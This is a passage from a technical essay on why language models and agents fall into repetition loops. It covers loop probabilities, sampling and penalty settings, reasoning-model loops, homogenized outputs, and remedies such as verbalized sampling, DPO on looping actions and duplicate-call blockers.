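|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 messages | practically zero |
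| 0.9 | 10 messages | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 messages | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 messages | 91% |
| 0.999975 | 40,000 messages | 99.8% |

The last row corresponds to the higher estimate for DJ Grok's weather report, about 40,000 messages. The lower estimate of 25,000 would need a p of 0.99996. An agent that repeats itself 99 times out of 100 seems badly stuck, but its chance of reaching 40,000 messages without breaking the loop is less than one in 10^174.

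This calculation assumes that p stays the same however long the run has lasted, and it treats a run as over at the first message that differs. But an agent that skips its phrase once still has the earlier copies in its context and may go straight back to it. If it drops the phrase with probability 0.01 and resumes it with probability 0.9 at each later message, the phrase will appear in about 99% of messages, even though an unbroken run lasts only 100 messages on average. A pattern that fills 99% of an agent's output, as DJ Gemini's template did, therefore doesn't require a p near 0.999975.

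Assuming a fixed p is the more serious problem, because self-reinforcement raises p during the run. Suppose p starts at 3/4, so the chance of breaking off is 1/4 after the first message, and that this chance then falls to 1/9, 1/16, and so on. Half of all runs would never end, whereas if the chance stayed at 1/4, runs would last four messages on average.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the general rule that a loop's probability of surviving is the product of its probabilities of continuing, p, at each repetition. If the probabilities of escape, 1 − p, shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, some loops never end. If p instead levels off below 1, every loop eventually ends, and the simple formula applies again once p reaches its ceiling. In both cases, a loop is much easier to break early than late.

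Sampling settings can make repetition certain. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, a model that samples from all tokens has only a 35% chance of repeating the whole sentence. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, each of those tokens reaches the threshold alone, so decoding discards every alternative and the chance rises to 100%. With the temperature lowered to 0.7 before the top-p step, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to have the same effect.

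Chen and Wang measured how often this happens in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The researchers repeated English and Chinese sentences and some hand-written lines up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these texts had no possible exit during the last ten repetitions. When the models sampled from all tokens, an exit was always possible, but the chance of taking it may be too small to matter in practice.

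The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty of fixed size only raises the probability at which a loop becomes inescapable. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, subtracting 1, 2 or 3 points from a token's score raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 or 0.9945, and self-reinforcement can push the token probabilities in a repeated sentence above all three. A penalty that grows with each use of a token works better, but it may cover only the most recent tokens. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, the default is the last 64 tokens, which is shorter than one of DJ Grok's longer broadcasts.

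Strong penalties also damage text that ought to repeat, such as program code, which constantly reuses the same names and symbols. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one small model, a penalty of 1.15 left code unaffected, but at 1.30 the model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program, with steadily worse syntax.

A more selective penalty called DRY acts on repeated sequences instead of single tokens and increases with the length of the match. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang showed that text in short fields therefore never builds up a long match, so the penalty stays small. All 199 loops that survived DRY in their free-running tests were of this kind. When they also counted how often the same continuation had occurred, the number of loops in 1,800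 outputs fell from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit.

### From sentences to messages and actions

The gap in DRY matters for agents because tool calls are mostly short fields between quotation marks and colons. Loops are also most common in structured text. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of Chen and Wang's structured outputs and none of their prose outputs. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of the structured outputs and 7% of the prose ones.

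An agent's history differs from a page of identical sentences because tool results, times of day and song titles come between one message and the next. In Chen and Wang's analysis, the number of repetitions completely determines the context of a loop, and new material breaks that condition. Copying a whole message also takes many token choices, any of which could depart from the original. Self-reinforcement could still occur with whole messages if a familiar opening is enough to make the model reproduce the rest. There is less direct evidence of this than of self-reinforcement in sentences.

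Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat actions from its history once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal. Because the context grew as the game went on, a harder stretch of the game or a general decline in performance on long inputs could have caused the same behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require running the agent from the same point in the game with a long history and with a short one.

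Yichao Ji of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, described something similar in July 2025. Agents working through a batch of similar items repeated their earlier actions because the context was full of them. Manus responds by adding small variations to the entries in the history. This makes sense if exact matches drive the copying, but it is a company's account of its own practice, not a controlled test. Attention heads that match similar patterns might also continue the copying when the wording changes.

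Such variation has to go into an entry when the harness first writes it, since changing older entries would mean redoing saved computation.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of repeated actions. It examines agents, built on small models, that repeat a tool call after it returns an error. The error should make another attempt less likely, but the history now also contains the text of the call, which the model can copy. The study isolates the effect of that text and finds the same kind of copying that Xu and colleagues measured for sentences.

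Clearing the context would remove the text an agent might copy, but also the error message that shows what went wrong. Losing history can itself lead to repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) cites other work in which repeatedly compressing the context made agents repeat more of their exploration. So copying is probably not the only reason agents repeat their actions.

### Loops inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can get stuck at that stage, before the harness has anything to act on. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts a run as an overflow if it reaches a 32,000-token limit without the marker that ends the reasoning, so the run contains no answer. The study checks for loops separately, because long reasoning isn't necessarily repetitive.

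Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

All the models looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Loops were also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its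 attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

A small model trained on a route-finding puzzle shows how a learning error can lead to a loop. The route runs from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. The training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. The model could not learn which branch was right, so it would be expected to split the 70% evenly among the five, giving each about 14%. Returning to the start still had a probability of about 30%, which made it the most probable single move. With greedy decoding, the model moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

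A model may go back to an easy earlier step because it splits the probability of the difficult correct step among several candidates, which can leave the easy step more likely than any one of them. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though it does not require the model to have an attitude to risk. They saw something similar in OpenThinker3-1.5B, which kept restating how to form a two-letter word instead of moving on. QwQ-32B made substantial progress without getting stuck when given the text from just before the final loop, so that text did not force a loop on a model that could take the next step.

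In a second version of the puzzle, the branches in the training examples were chosen at random, so there was no difficult choice to learn. Under greedy decoding, the model still kept returning to the same branches. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and its runner-up was the same on 60%. Self-reinforcement could explain the repeated top choice, since each earlier choice was in the context, but greedy decoding never picks the runner-up, so part of the preference must have come from the trained model itself.

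Pipis and colleagues find that once a loop has begun, the probability of continuing it rises, an effect they describe as a catalyst. A small share of looping examples in the training data is enough to cause this. When one training example in a thousand moved endlessly back and forth between the start and a junction, the model behaved normally at first, but its probability of going back approached 1 the longer it looped.

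In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) treat self-reinforcement as central to loops. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long division to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
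|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

According to Duan and colleagues, a statement loop starts when the model cannot find a solution but doesn't stop. Its text fills with words such as "But" and "Wait" that introduce yet another attempt, and it goes over the same ideas in different words before any sentence repeats exactly. Attention then keeps the loop going, because it falls mainly on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetitions, they receive even more attention and become even more probable.

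In both explanations, the trouble begins when the model cannot manage the next step. Pipis and colleagues argue that the trained model already gives too much probability to going back and that repetition only makes the loop harder to escape, whereas Duan and colleagues argue that the text produced so far draws the model's attention into the cycle. The experiment with QwQ-32B supports Pipis and colleagues on how loops start. It doesn't settle how they continue, because QwQ-32B received the text from before the loop, not text that already contained fifty repetitions. Duan and colleagues' evidence on attention is largely correlational, since attention and repetition rose together.

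They also disagree about model size. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues report no significant connection. The difference may come from the kind of loop counted. In the table, statement loops become rarer with size in both Qwen families, and only numerical loops show no such trend. Pipis and colleagues used contest problems and looked for long repeated passages, so they were probably counting mostly statement loops.

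Because they disagree about the cause, the two groups propose different remedies. Raising the temperature reduced looping in both studies, but Pipis and colleagues regard it as a stopgap. In a version of the puzzle whose training examples included attempts at wrong branches, a model at temperature 1 still took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. They would rather change the training, for instance by adding hints at the steps a student model finds hard. Duan and colleagues try to predict loops from the model's internal states. Their detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, usually more than 1,000 tokens before the repetition began, but it also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs. It needs access to the model's internal states, which users of closed models don't have.

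Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models, did not loop on the ordinary AIME problems that Duan and colleagues used for comparison. Their low rates of looping on LoopBench suggest that stronger models are less prone to verbatim loops. Newer models may behave differently, though, and a model that rarely loops within one answer could still repeat itself across a month of messages.

Searches for repeated 30-token sequences may also miss less obvious forms of repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, which tested open models with up to 31 billion parameters, describes "doom looping", in which a model given a large budget keeps returning to one uncertain fact and rephrasing it for thousands of tokens without settling it.

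## Why the same scheduled prompt gives the same answer

A scheduled job that runs in an isolated session has no text from earlier runs to copy, yet it can still deliver nearly the same message every morning. Its prompt changes little apart from the date, so the model gives almost the same probabilities to the possible answers each time. Each run samples afresh from those probabilities, so if one answer has most of the probability, most runs will return it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model that was supposed to match a target distribution returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

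Repetition of this kind should be about as common in the first week as in the tenth, because no run affects the next. DJ Gemini's catchphrase, by contrast, became more frequent over time. If the model and the prompt stayed the same, an owner who keeps a log can use the trend to help tell the two causes apart.

### How similar repeated answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, settings that leave plenty of room for chance. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity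 among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8.

Two answers to one request will score high simply because they share a subject, a language and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect on answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

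Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so other topics should produce less repetition.

They also object that nobody had asked people the same questions, and that human writers have long favoured rivers too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) does include a human comparison. Thennal and Hatzel took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, with stories that people had posted in reply, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. An automated method then judged which of two stories was closer to a third. When one of the two came from the same source as the third, the method picked it about 31% of the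 time for human stories and 63% to 90% of the time for the models.

An agent writing a daily column, however, should be compared with one writer who remembers yesterday's column. Even if a hundred people would each choose the river, a columnist who used it on Monday would probably look for something else on Tuesday. An agent in an isolated session can't do this without a record of Monday's column.

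### How a preference for typical text narrows the answers

Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text and then adjust it to produce answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, where both answers in a pair had the same rating for correctness. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The weight of this bias, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, where zero would mean no bias.

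Correctness is only one part of quality, so this isn't quite proof of bias. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

If the bias exists, its effect on training follows in a few steps. Let b(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, and q(y) the answer's real quality. The reward is then

reward(y) = q(y) + α log b(y).

Training looks for new probabilities p(y) that earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises the average, over the model's answers, of

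reward(y) − β log(p(y)/b(y)),

where β sets the penalty for moving away. At the best p, this expression has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the higher one would improve the average. Solving for p gives

p(y) ∝ b(y) × exp(reward(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Inserting the reward turns the term α log b(y) into another power of b(y), so

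p(y) ∝ b(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of answers that were already common. Suppose a morning bulletin has two equally good openings, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With γ = 3, cubing these gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. The chance that the bulletins on two mornings open the same way rises from 52% to 65%.

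The effect is much stronger when there are many good answers. If one opening has a probability of 0.1 and ninety others have 0.01 each, the same power raises the first to about 0.92. The opening then appears on about eleven days in twelve, instead of one in ten with the base model, even though the others are no worse.

The value 3 is only an illustration. The actual power depends on β. Also, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the probabilities of individual tokens, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

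Raters' preferences can't be the only cause either. Zhang and colleagues scored the diversity of poems written by public versions of the Tulu 3 models from successive stages of training. They defined diversity as 100% minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. Most of the loss came before that last stage, which is the one the formula describes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also reports a 62% drop in diversity between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

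The example answers used in training may themselves be repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Raising the temperature

A temperature of 3 would cancel the power of 3 in the example and bring back 0.6 and 0.4. But it would also weaken the quality term, so a garbled opening that was 1,000 times less likely than a good one would become only ten times less likely. In practice, decoding applies the temperature to each token separately, so a long text has many chances to go wrong.

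This trade-off limits how much variety a higher temperature can add. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories covered by 990 ideas from 22 to 23, while people's ideas covered 28. At 2.0 the output was often incoherent. Thennal and Hatzel also found that temperature did little to make stories more varied.

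*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more benefit from raising the temperature, with gains in diversity up to 2.0. However, reasoning in a mixture of languages at 1.0 produced about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0. Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less probable than the top choice, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p has no demonstrated benefit for diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

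Some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, don't offer a temperature setting. Where it exists, an owner should at least avoid values near zero for creative work, since they remove most of the variation the model still has.

### Asking for several candidates

Asking for originality is easier but unreliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings were further apart, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid clichéd character names, repetition increased slightly in 13 of 20 models.

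Verbalized sampling, the method that gives Zhang and colleagues' paper its title, asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. The prompt can also restrict the answers to those with a probability below 0.10. The reasoning is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a single stock joke, whereas a typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several. In creative writing, the method increased measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

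| Task | Single answers | Answers from a list | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions, compared with 87.2% for one version of verbalized sampling and 77.6% for another.

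A scheduled job usually needs only one of the candidate messages. If the model chooses, it may well return to the typical answer, so a program should pick one at random instead. The model could also generate the same five candidates the next day, since it has no record of them.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this combination in a study of 44,782 stories. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one. Even with no record of earlier stories, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Adding a counter outside the model, which rejected names that were already too common, brought the average chance down from 7.3% to 0.4%. The full procedure used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing. However, names are unusually easy to count, and it would be harder to write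 a program that recognises when two columns make the same argument.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

The most natural remedy is to include previous outputs in the prompt and tell the model to write something different. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, compared this with two alternatives, using one model at temperature 0 to write 1,000 recipes with each method. Semantic coverage, an embedding-based measure of the recipes' range, was 13.1% when separate requests differed only by a random code, 35.1% when the prompt included a growing list of earlier titles and an instruction not to repeat them, and 47.0% when the model first produced 100 themes and then wrote ten recipes for each.

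The list of titles clearly helped in that test, but Thennal and Hatzel found little benefit from negative prompting, which gives the model earlier stories as examples to avoid. The tasks and models differed, but the amount of old text may also matter. A full story includes an opening, a structure and a style that the model might copy, whereas a title identifies what to avoid in a few words.

That brings the history back into an isolated session. If the prompt contains ten old bulletins that all begin with the weather and end with the same farewell, they make that pattern more probable even when the instruction is to write something new. The model may follow the instruction for the subject and copy everything else, as DJ Gemini did when it placed new events in its old template. The new bulletin then becomes the eleventh example. Running the same task with only the old titles in the prompt,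 and again with the full texts, would show how much of the problem comes from copying.

Forbidding certain items can also shift the repetition to others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance of a match fell to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared, such as "Hemlock", which Gemma used 44 times. The share of names in English stories that occur in an official register fell from 52% to 20%, because the models invented names to replace the banned ones.

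*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that including earlier answers in the prompt can produce variety, but that the models' underlying distributions remain narrow. A harness therefore has to prompt for variety on every run. It can reduce the risk of copying by supplying short notes on past subjects and checking the finished text against the archive. It can also assign each run a different theme, as in Farmer's best method, so that the prompts differ.

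### When the same wording is useful

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that how sameness is measured and remedied should depend on the task. A nightly backup report is easier to read if it always has the same wording, because the reader can go straight to the number of failed files. A radio broadcast or a column has to offer something new, so repeating the same text is a fault even if every sentence is true.

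Methods that make a column less repetitive could make the backup report less accurate. Asking for unlikely answers makes sense for a joke, but only one count of failed files is correct, and an unlikely answer would probably be wrong. In a bulletin that mixes facts with commentary, the harness can insert the readings directly and ask the model for varied candidates only for the commentary.

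## Repeated tool calls when the history is compressed

Many long-running agents work with a compressed history, a middle ground between an isolated session, which has no record of earlier runs, and a full history, which leaves all the agent's old text for it to copy. Compression removes repetitive text, but it usually increases repeated tool calls, because an agent that no longer sees that it has run a command is likely to run it again.

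Researchers at Google and three American universities measured these repeated calls in *DeLoop* (October 2026) and trained agents to make fewer of them. AgentBench (2023), a benchmark for agents, had already found that agents exceeded their turn limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. MAST (2025), a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, also includes repeated steps.

### Identifying a looping action

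The researchers give each step t of a run a signature,

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t),

where a_t is the tool call, o_t is the result, and κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. Step t is a looping action if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i. The results have to match exactly, byte for byte. A run with at least one looping action counts as a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

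One example comes from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. The agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next online server that the agent has not marked as visited, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the server at that position. The agent then repeats the search twice without marking the server, and gets the same result both times. Only the two repeated searches count as looping actions. If the agent had marked the server before searching again, the search would have returned something else and would not have counted.

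Even a single repeat twenty steps after the original is enough to count a run as looping. Looping runs by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 6.5 looping actions.

The definition also compares a call with every earlier step in the run, including those no longer in the agent's context. *DeLoop* describes a looping action as one that adds no new information, but after compression a repeated call may recover information the agent has lost. For example, if the summary left out the server's position, repeating the search is a sensible way to get it back.

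### How compression adds repeated calls

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 300 CodeGym tasks, with up to 30 rounds for each. Whenever the history exceeded a limit, the harness kept the system prompt, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarised everything in between. It was instructed to keep exact values, tool results and the actions it had carried out in the summary.

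| History given to Qwen3-8B | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summarised above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Cut to 4,096 tokens, with no summary | 65.3% |

At the 4,096-token limit, looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Looser forms of repetition, such as nearly identical calls, changed little or became less common.

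Gemini models also looped more when the history was compressed, at a limit of 1,400 tokens. On the same tasks, with one run per task and setting, the loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 46.5% to 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The headline 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares all the full-history runs with only those compressed runs that were long enough to trigger compression, and long runs loop more anyway. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with the full history (44.0% of runs) as with compression (43.7%), perhaps because it made little use of its history.

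To find out why compression has this effect, the researchers took 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the most recent tool call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

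This is good causal evidence because the two versions differed only in that record. But it does not measure the normal effect of compression, because the harness always kept the six most recent messages and would not have removed the latest call. The agent was also not necessarily making a mistake, since it was reasonable to make the call if it was the obvious next step and nothing in the context showed that the agent had already made it.

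A further test used 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had actually looped:

| What the context contained | Samples that made the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0% |
| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% |
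| The full history with that record removed | 53.3% |

So the agent repeated the call much less often when it knew the result, but a plan to make the call did not reduce repeats. The form of the record mattered little. In a similar test on other tasks, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. A good summary could therefore prevent many repeats without keeping the original text.

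In 25.2% of the runs with compressed history, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The first figure is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to have added the second group of loops to those that would have happened anyway.

A small risk of repeating a call at each step can make a loop likely over a whole run. If the risk were 3.3% at every step, about one run in three would contain a loop after 12 steps, the average length of a full-history run, and 97% would after 100 steps. The real chance varies from step to step, but an agent that runs for months takes far more than 100 steps.

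*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) also found both kinds of repeat in data-analysis agents. In one group of models, 81% of repeated actions re-checked a result that the agent still had. In another group, only 14% did, and most were attempts to recover information that compression had dropped.

Adding an explicit list of past actions did little to reduce loops in Qwen3-8B. The loop rate was 57.3% with ordinary summaries. It was 52.0% when the summary included a trace of every executed call, 54.0% when it included warnings about past actions, and 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried. These variants ran only once, so differences of a few points may be chance. A memory from which the agent could retrieve old entries did better, at 42.7%.

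It is unclear why a one-line statement worked so well in the controlled test when a ledger worked so badly in full runs. The 8-billion-parameter model may have written poor ledgers. The record's effect also faded over time. Right after a call had run, the agent repeated it in 4.9% of samples, compared with 16.5% at the later point where it had looped. An entry in the middle of a long list may have even less effect.

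### Training an agent on its own loops

Since the agent often ignored a record it had, the researchers changed the model itself. They ran the compressed agent on training tasks and used their definition to flag looping actions. They used each looping action as the rejected example in a pair, but only if the agent later got out of the loop. The preferred example was the first later action in the same run that was neither a looping action nor a repeat of the rejected call. In the server task, the preferred action was marking the server, and the rejected action was searching again.

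Both examples in a pair share the context from just before the looping action, so the model learns what to do at the point where it went wrong. This method needs no correct answers or human ratings, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed their task. The preferred action is the agent's first action that was not a repeat, so it is not necessarily a good one. In one pair it is a final answer.

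The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let p be a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ its probability under the original, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin is

m = log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)),

and training minimises

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

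The constant β was 0.05. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

DPO rewards only a wider gap in log-probability between the preferred and looping responses, so it can succeed even if both become less likely. Here, the average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6 for the looping responses and from −44.0 to −51.1 for the preferred ones. The gap therefore grew by a margin m of about 85, so βm was about 4.25 and the loss was 0.014.

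Training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate under compression from 57.3% to 6.1% and shortened the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Loops on calls still in the context fell from 25.2% of runs to 3.2%, so the trained agent wasn't only guessing what a summary had left out. Both the preferred action and the looping action in each training pair contributed to the improvement. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%, and pairing looping actions with random earlier actions from the same history left it at 41.9%.

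The agent mainly learned to avoid the repeated call. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, on tasks outside the training pairs, the agent continued the loop in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6% before training. It took the recorded way out of the loop in about 20% of cases, as it had before, but ended the task in 24.0%, up from 3.6%.

The evidence suggests that this change did not simply produce an agent that gives up early. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of runs, the same share as the untrained agent, which took 13 steps. The trained agent also looped less at every stage of a run. In steps 6 to 10, for example, looping actions fell from 22.3% of steps to 4.1%.

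But training also suppressed some useful repeats. Calls that repeated an earlier one and returned something new fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. At 80 points where it was reasonable to repeat a call because its result had changed before, the agent repeated it in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%. An agent that checks the same inbox every half hour depends on such calls, and CodeGym does not test that kind of job.

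### Blocking, interrupting and penalising repeats

Retraining requires access to the model's weights. A harness can instead refuse a repeated call or interrupt the agent. The researchers compared several such measures with their own method and with reinforcement learning, all on Qwen3-8B with the 4,096-token limit.

| Change | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
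| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Reflexion when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
| Temperature raised to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 16.99 |
| GRPO with a penalty for looping actions | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
| DPO on loop pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

The duplicate blocker refuses to run an exact repeat and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its 46.7% loop rate includes refused calls. Counting only calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%, slightly lower than after DPO. The agent still tried to repeat calls about as often, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The model still had to write each refused call, so the blocker saved no computation, but it does prevent repeated side effects, such as a second identical email. Combined with the trained model, it reduced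 executed loops to 1.3% of runs.

A duplicate blocker could be harmful when an agent runs on a schedule. Suppose an agent makes the same call to a thermometer every hour. If the blocker keeps its record for the whole day, the agent gets the first reading every time and keeps reporting 56 degrees as the day warms up. The agent would appear to be stuck, but the cause would be the harness returning an old reading.

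Reflexion, which has the model write a critique of its own attempt before continuing, failed here, as did a simple reminder. A reminder worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data. The loop stopped after 12 of the 14 reminders. That agent kept calling a tool after it should have finished, so it only had to write a summary to end the loop. A CodeGym agent has to find a different next move, which is harder. The 14 cases also had no comparison group, so some of those loops might have ended without a reminder.

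GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts and training favours those that score above their average. GRPO with a penalty for every looping action came closest to DPO. Giving one score for the whole run was much less effective, leaving the loop rate at 47.3%, probably because the score didn't indicate which actions had lowered it.

Deployed harnesses usually intervene only after a few repeats. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when the same action has produced the same result four times. It also checks for three repeated errors and for two actions that keep alternating, and it can halt the run automatically. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row. Waiting for several repeats reduces false alarms, but these checks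 can still flag an agent that is correctly monitoring something that hasn't changed.

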